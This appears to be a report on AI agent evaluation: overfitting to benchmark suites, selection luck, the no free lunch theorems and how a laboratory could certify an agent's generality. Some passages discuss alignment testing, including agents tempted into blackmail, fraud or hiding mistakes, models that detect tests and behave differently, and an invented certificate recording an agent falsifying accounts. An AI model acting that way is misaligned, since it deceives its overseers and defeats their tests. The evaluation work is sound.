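Two theoretical papers support parts of this account. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds a threshold of task diversity below which a model has to memorise, and this threshold does not depend on the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, diverse training can produce almost no error on a task that could not have appeared in training. Diversity speeds up learning in that model only if the tasks share some structure.

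*Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a program to predict whether real language-model agents would succeed, using records of their attempts. The program's score is the chance that it rates a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On attempts by a model left out of training, it averaged 0.795 when its training data came from one other model and 0.835 when the data came from two. It scored about 0.86 on models included in its training data. All the models attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from the variety of models.

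Adding benchmarks did not help in the same way. The program did no better than an untrained version on benchmarks left out of training, however many others it had trained on. Variation of the right kind is therefore not always enough. A handful of benchmarks may be too few, as 100 levels were in CoinRun, or the signs of success in one benchmark may have little in common with those in another.

### Three routes to overfitting

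A suite's scores can become misleading because the agent memorises, because its developers tune it, or because a field keeps whatever scores well.

Memorisation is the easiest case to understand. In the 2018 GVGAI learning contest, the DQN agent did well only on the secret level that resembled a training level. This overfitting came from the agent's own training, and testing on new levels was enough to reveal it.

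Developers can overfit a system without the agent memorising anything. The harness experiment by Lehmann and Vahdati isolates this kind of overfitting, with language models doing the developers' job. The game-playing model never changed, so the extra improvement on the development games came from edits to the software around it. The average gain on held-out games was small, but scores rose on 13 of them, by as much as 20 points, and fell on seven, by as much as 15.

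A field can overfit even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose many teams each try one sensible idea, and everyone adopts the idea with the highest score. Some of that score will be luck, or a chance match between the idea and the suite. Chatbot Arena let individual companies do this on a smaller scale, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result.

### The best of twenty equal versions

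Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times, so their results can be used to estimate how much selection alone can add to a score. The scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with an average of 48.53 and a standard deviation of 3.99.

Now suppose a developer has 20 versions that are all equally good, runs each of them once and keeps the winner. If luck follows a normal distribution, then

expected lead of the best version over the average = standard deviation × c

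where c is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tried | c | Expected lead by luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points |

The best of 20 equally good versions will look about 7.5 points better than their average, which is more than twice the average held-out gain from two rounds of revision. The formula also roughly matches the ten real runs. It predicts that the best run will beat their average by 6.1 points, and the actual difference was 6.8.

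These ten runs tested the harness whose score had apparently jumped to 53.56 after a single revision. They averaged five points below that. The 53.56 was a lucky result, but the improvement was real, since all ten runs easily beat the earlier version's score.

Luck matters more when there are fewer tasks. With five games instead of 20, the standard deviation would double if the games varied by a similar amount, and the best of 20 equally good versions would lead the average version by about 15 points. Real versions differ in quality. If their true quality also had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, the top scorer on 20 games would lead by about 10.5 points on average, and half of that lead would reflect better quality.

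Rerunning the winner removes the luck but not any fit to particular games, because the same version will have the same advantage on those games every time. Only testing on new games can reveal that fit.

The calculation may seem to contradict Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, who argue that choosing among many models causes little overfitting. They have large test sets in mind. A standard bound that they use implies that, with 95% confidence, no candidate's test score is inflated by more than

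√((ln k + ln 20) ÷ 2n)

where k is the number of candidates, n is the number of test items and scores run from 0 to 1. With 10,000 photographs, the limit is 1.2 percentage points for one candidate and only 2.2 points for the best of a thousand. With 20 games and a thousand candidates, it is 50 points, which is almost no guarantee at all.

The bound assumes that the test items are a random sample and that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw the results. Public benchmarks don't fully meet either assumption, but the bound still helps explain why years of competition on ImageNet left the rankings largely reliable, and why a suite of 20 games protects much less against overfitting.

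### Four results that count against a pessimistic reading

YOLOBOT won four of eight GVGAI planning contests on secret games, which it could not have done if suites produced nothing but overfitting. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with ten equally good entrants in every contest, the chance that any of them would win at least four of the eight is about 5%, and lower with more entrants. YOLOBOT's planning was general within the range of GVGAI games, as long as it had the simulator.

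The gains from varied training show that overfitting is not inevitable. With enough training levels, CoinRun's generalisation gap almost disappeared. But the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the result shows generalisation only to new levels of the same kind.

The stable rankings on the rebuilt ImageNet test show that people can select programs by one public test for nearly a decade and still make real progress. But the rebuilt test contains only more photographs of the same kind, so the rankings are not evidence about other tasks.

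GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case for a pessimist to explain. It scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's withheld games, and its ability to discover rules extended to text games. No success could contradict the pattern if "the variation present in development" can mean nearly everything people have written, so it is too easy to reply that Astra's training was so varied that almost nothing lay outside it. A fair test would compare Astra with an otherwise identical model trained on a narrower range of material, but nobody has published one.

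### Why broad pretraining may be different

There is still reason to think that broad pretraining differs from tuning to a suite. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a grid, but most of a language model's training data does not. A shortcut that works only on grids does not help the model predict a legal contract or repair a program, so training on all of these together should favour methods that work more widely. Goddard and colleagues saw this change on a small scale when they widened the cap.

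The cases also differ in what they select for. A developer who edits a harness after every run on five games keeps the changes that work on those five. Pretraining mostly rewards a model for predicting text, which has no direct connection to its score on any particular suite. This only partly protects against overfitting, because benchmark scores can influence which training data developers choose and which version they release.

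A third reason is that a broadly trained model may learn the task during the test. Astra did much better on the withheld games when the harness preserved its reasoning between actions. A model that had only memorized solutions would have benefited much less from this. The result does not show where the ability to learn came from, since training on thousands of invented grid games could also have taught the model to keep track of what it finds.

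Broader training data is also more likely to include the test. And broad abilities do not guarantee that a model will use them well, because the training that shapes its behaviour can still be narrow. Claude 4 models had very broad pretraining, but Anthropic blamed their misbehaviour as agents on safety training that was nearly all chat.

### The no free lunch theorems

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out general learning. They imply that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem.

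Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a small example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. The table compares two rules, "always predict T" and "predict T on the first day, then repeat yesterday's result":

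| History | Errors, always T | Errors, repeat yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Both columns contain one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, so each rule averages 1.5 errors. The same is true of all 128 possible rules. If all eight histories are equally likely, no rule does better on average than guessing.

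The equal weighting produces this result. Under it, even after two tasty bowls, the third is as likely to be bad as good. More generally, it assumes that the past contains no information about the future, so nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers one algorithm has to show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the equal weighting first, and has not done so.

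For any fixed procedure that turns data into conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well, so no learner is universal in the strictest sense. But a system could still handle every task people care about if it failed only in situations that nobody will ever encounter.

Goldblum and colleagues add that the problems people care about are very unusual. Among all possible strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a typical problem in Wolpert's average has almost no pattern to find, whereas real datasets compress well. The team also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still fit the correct labels more easily than random ones, which suggests that a bias toward simple patterns is useful far beyond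 the field a network was designed for. Ashlock, Pérez-Liébana and Saunders (2017) make a similar claim in the title of their paper, *General video game playing escapes the no free lunch theorem*.

Shared structure makes a general learner possible, but it doesn't show that the agent with the highest score on a particular suite is a general learner. An agent that does well has found regularities in its tasks. Some hold almost everywhere, such as the tendency of moving objects to keep moving, while others hold only inside the suite, such as a dock always being in the top right corner. Both kinds raise the score in the same way, and we can't use a theorem about all possible problems to distinguish them.

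## How to build an evaluation that can support a claim of generality

Suppose a company asks an independent laboratory to certify that its agent can learn unfamiliar games. An average score over 250 levels might not show this, because the agent may have practised on similar levels, or the company may have submitted the best of thirty versions. With a more careful procedure, the laboratory can rule out some of these problems and disclose the rest.

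### State the range first

The laboratory should first write down which tasks the certificate will cover, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a particular task belongs. For example, it could specify "single-player browser games that wait for the player's move, take under 20 minutes and need no specialist knowledge" rather than just "games". It should then divide these tasks into families, such as games about pushing objects, card games with hidden hands and word games.

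An alignment test needs the same preparation. For an office assistant that can read email and edit company records, the range might be every situation in which breaking a rule would help it finish its work. The families would then be kinds of rule-breaking, such as blackmail, fraud and hiding a mistake.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, similarly advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out, because the definition limits what they can claim later.

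### Withhold whole families

NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of a benchmark's items and keep the rest for the final score. It calls failing to separate these two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

These percentages apply to items, and in a suite of games a random split of items would rarely withhold an entire game. If each game has five levels and the laboratory withholds a random quarter of all levels, over 99% of the withheld levels will come from games that also have levels in the tuning set, so the test will mostly cover new levels of familiar games. To test whether the agent can handle new kinds of game, the laboratory has to withhold every game in some families.

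*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) separates training tasks from test tasks differently for each subject. For spreadsheets, it withholds individual tasks that use the same types of operation as the training tasks, so a good score supports a claim only about new tasks of familiar types. For software, it withholds whole projects, so a good score supports a claim about unfamiliar projects.

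To measure overfitting, the laboratory should also withhold some new games from the families that the developer knows, matched in difficulty to the development games. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, had public and withheld puzzles that were meant to be comparable. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a small drop that suggests little overfitting. ARC-AGI-3's withheld games are harder and less familiar, so they cannot measure overfitting in this way, but they are a tougher test of how far an agent's ability extends to new families.

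### Freeze the system, then write the tasks

The developer next freezes an exact version of the model, harness, settings and stored notes. The task writers start work only after this, so their tasks cannot have been in the system's training data or influenced its design.

The people writing the test should not watch the system play while they write it. A laboratory can also adjust scenarios to search for failures, as Lynch and colleagues did, but it should report that search separately from the fixed test.

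A frozen agent may still learn during a game. The laboratory should disclose whether the agent carries notes from one game to the next, because if it does, the order of the games could affect its score.

### Count the attempts and name the harness

Each score a developer receives reveals something about the withheld tasks. A developer who keeps the best of several attempts also benefits from luck, by about 7.5 points for the best of twenty equally good versions in the earlier calculation. The simplest rule is to allow one attempt on the final test and provide a separate validation set for earlier versions, as GVGAI does. The laboratory should publish the number of attempts on both sets, including withdrawn ones. It should also register its own analysis plan before testing, so that it cannot choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

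The harness matters because a certificate can describe either a finished product or the model inside it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured how well a ranking reflects real differences:

reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from noise)

Reliability, where 1 means no noise, was 0.94–0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness. It was only 0.15–0.84 for models by themselves, partly because some models suit some harnesses better than others. A certificate for a model therefore needs results from several harnesses, although a certificate for a product can name just one.

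### How many families, games and levels

Suppose the laboratory tests five families, with ten games in each and five levels per game. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between families, 15 between games in the same family and 10 between levels of the same game. If the laboratory drew all of them at random, the standard error of the average, which is roughly how far it typically falls from the true average over the whole range, would be

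standard error = √(20² ÷ 5 + 15² ÷ 50 + 10² ÷ 250) = √(80 + 4.5 + 0.4) ≈ 9.2 points

Nearly all of the error comes from having only five families. The table shows how other designs compare:

| Design | Families | Games per family | Levels per game | Total levels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 5 | 250 | 9.2 |
| Twice the levels per game | 5 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 9.2 |
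| Twice the games per family | 5 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 9.1 |
| Twice the families | 10 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 6.5 |
| More families, same total | 25 | 2 | 5 | 250 | 4.6 |

Even an unlimited number of games from the original five families would only reduce the error to 8.9 points. Spreading the original 250 levels over 25 families would halve the error.

The true uncertainty is larger than these numbers, because the laboratory has to estimate the spread between families from the few it tested. With five families, a 95% interval would extend about 26 points either side of the average, so an average of 70% would have an interval from about 44% to 96%. With ten families, the interval would extend about 15 points either side.

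If the laboratory claims only that the agent can play games from these five families, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals, and two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

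Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in rankings of real agents. They project that spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding any number of similar tasks to a single benchmark, without adding harnesses, would raise reliability by at most 0.10.

Families do not always differ this much. On MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 72.2% of the variance to differences between questions within a category and only 7.7% to differences between categories. Adding a new subject to MMLU would therefore add little beyond the extra questions. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found that a balanced set of ten tasks predicted how models would rank on held-out tasks slightly better than ten randomly chosen tasks did (by 0.04 in rank correlation).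 For most subjects, however, the balanced set was not clearly better than ten tasks from that subject alone. A laboratory should therefore run a small pilot to measure the spread between families before it decides how to spend its budget.

When a language model grades the answers, it adds another source of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if a grader favours some systems over others, only adding more graders, not more test items, can fix this. The same applies to alignment tests in which one monitor decides what counts as cheating.

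### Report more than the average

The laboratory should publish absolute scores beside any ranking, since an agent can rank first and still lose most of its games. It should also report the generalisation gap between training and held-out tasks, with human scores on both sets to show how much of the gap is due to a difference in difficulty.

Reporting a result for each family is just as important. The same network of institutes agreed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately. This matters most for alignment, where a low average failure rate can hide frequent failures under one kind of temptation.

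The worst family will usually look somewhat worse than it is because of chance. In the ten-family design, an agent equally good at every family would still have a lowest family average about 8 points below its overall average. The laboratory can check whether a low score is due to chance by writing more games for the worst families and testing the agent again, as long as it reports the new results separately.

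### Retire tasks that have leaked

A laboratory that tests a commercial model over the internet reveals its tasks to the model's developer. Some developers offer a mode in which they do not keep the data, but using it can change the system being tested. Land's semi-private run used OpenAI's version of this mode, which also disabled tool calling. Land thinks this may explain part of the 3-point drop.

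The laboratory should therefore give every task an expiry date and keep replacements ready. Replacing tasks makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the new tasks may be easier or harder. To adjust for this, the laboratory can run a few older systems, and if possible some people, on both the old and new tasks. If an older system scores 50% on the old set and 42% on the new one, the new set is probably about 8 points harder for systems like it.

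### Secrecy makes a test hard to audit

OpenAI cited flawed tests as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders cannot check a private suite for such flaws, and they have to trust that the laboratory did not favour a client.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different audiences. The public might receive the methods, settings and a few made-up example tasks, while a government body or independent reviewer inspects the real ones. Evaluators should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

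The institute proposes withholding part of each dataset to check for contamination. It adds that the withheld part has to be large because developers can train on synthetic data modelled on published tasks, but how large is still an open question. ARC Prize now withholds a much larger share of its tasks than it did before. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four withheld games for every public one.

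Retiring tasks also lets outsiders audit them later. Before the test, the laboratory can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When the laboratory retires and releases the tasks, anyone can confirm that they are the originals and check them for mistakes.

### Generated, renewed and adaptively chosen tasks

Writing new tasks for every certificate takes a lot of work, so some designs automate part of it. For *AI GameStore*, a language model wrote the games, and Ying and colleagues gave it an average of 4.7 rounds of feedback per game, at about two minutes per round. People can also request variants with new rules, which makes leaked games easy to replace.

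But one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote all 100 games, using a small set of programming libraries. The games may share unnoticed patterns that a system could learn, much as some GVGAI agents overfitted to a level generator. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, may have had an advantage if its own output has some of the same patterns. One way to check is to add games written by people and by other companies' models and see whether the results change. Li and colleagues did a partial check of this kind by testing their search procedures on existing games as well as synthesised ones.

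NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme that gets varied tasks from outside contributors. NIST invites organisations to supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and acts as a neutral host, running the models itself. Tasks from many independent organisations are less likely to share unnoticed patterns than tasks from one generator. The programme started in July 2026 with only three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. With three families and the spread assumed above, the standard error would be at least 11.5 points, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks.

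Other researchers get by with fewer trials by choosing which to run as results come in. Stephenson and colleagues used such a method to find the best agent for each game. It estimates a range of plausible win rates for every pairing of agent and game, then runs the pairing whose result could most reduce the win rate it expects to lose by choosing the wrong agents. It repeats this until it has used up its allotted trials. If two agents both seem to win a game nearly every time, it runs few trials to decide which is better.

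This method is efficient for choosing agents but unsuitable for certifying that one is general, because it soon stops testing an agent on the games where it looks hopeless, and those are the most important games to report. Choosing a small set of representative games suits certification better, but if the choice relies on how existing agents performed, the set may not be representative for a new kind of agent. A safer compromise is to fix the list of families and games in advance and use early results only to decide how many times to repeat each one.

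### The cost of human baselines

Human scores are expensive to collect. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to build a benchmark of 135 games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants received $115–140 per session and $5 for each game they solved. If each person attended one session, the session fees totaled between $56,000 and $68,000, not counting bonuses, staff or game design.

Ying and colleagues also had about ten people play each game, but for only two minutes each, which would be too short for longer games. A laboratory with little money could collect human scores for a random sample of games in every family, which would at least show whether the withheld families are harder.

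Hardy and colleagues estimate that planning a test around its main sources of error could cut its cost by up to 83%. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute suggests starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision.

### No sample covers everything

The procedure does not solve the most basic objection, which is that a general system should be able to handle tasks nobody has thought of, and no laboratory can sample those. The standard errors above also assume that the laboratory drew its families at random from the stated range. In practice, people think of the families, so kinds of game that are hard to invent or score will be missing.

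A certificate can still be useful if its range is limited, but a developer may choose an easy range and advertise the result as general. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance from January 2026 recommends qualified claims that do not extend beyond a benchmark's intended scope. NIST's *FAQs* for its own testing programme warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that publishing a result does not mean that NIST endorses the product.

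Official guidance is weakest on alignment. The NAAIMES document leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and mostly leaves tests of agents to other publications. It warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and that a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its output. The network plans further work on agents. Until then, laboratories that certify good behaviour will themselves have to adapt the advice on testing capabilities.

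### What a certificate could say

Here is a certificate for the company's agent, with invented results from ten withheld families:

> From 2 to 13 November, Laboratory L tested version 2.1 of Agent A, which its developer froze on 1 September. The agent ran in harness H without internet access. It had one attempt at this test, after three attempts at a separate validation set. The test covers single-player browser games that wait for the player's move, take under 20 minutes and need no specialist knowledge. After the freeze, we wrote 100 games in ten families that the developer had not seen. The agent completed 71% of their 500 levels. For other families like these, we estimate an average between 56% and 86% (95% interval). Its worst results were in card games with hidden hands (31%) and word games (44%). The agent completed 88% of levels in the development games and 84% in new games from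 the same families. People playing for the first time completed 86% of levels in both of those sets and 82% in the ten new families. This certificate does not cover real-time games, longer games or tasks other than games, which we did not test.

The agent's score drops by 17 points between the development games and the new families, while people's scores drop by 4, so extra difficulty probably explains only a small part of the agent's drop.

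A certificate of good behaviour has to be more cautious, since even a perfect record on 25 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of 11%. It might read:

> We ran version 2.1 of Agent A ten times in each of 40 scenarios, covering eight kinds of temptation that its developer had not seen. It broke its instructions in 6 of the 400 runs, all in two scenarios about falsifying accounts. In 22 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. We do not know how often it would break its instructions when faced with other temptations, or when it believes nobody is checking.
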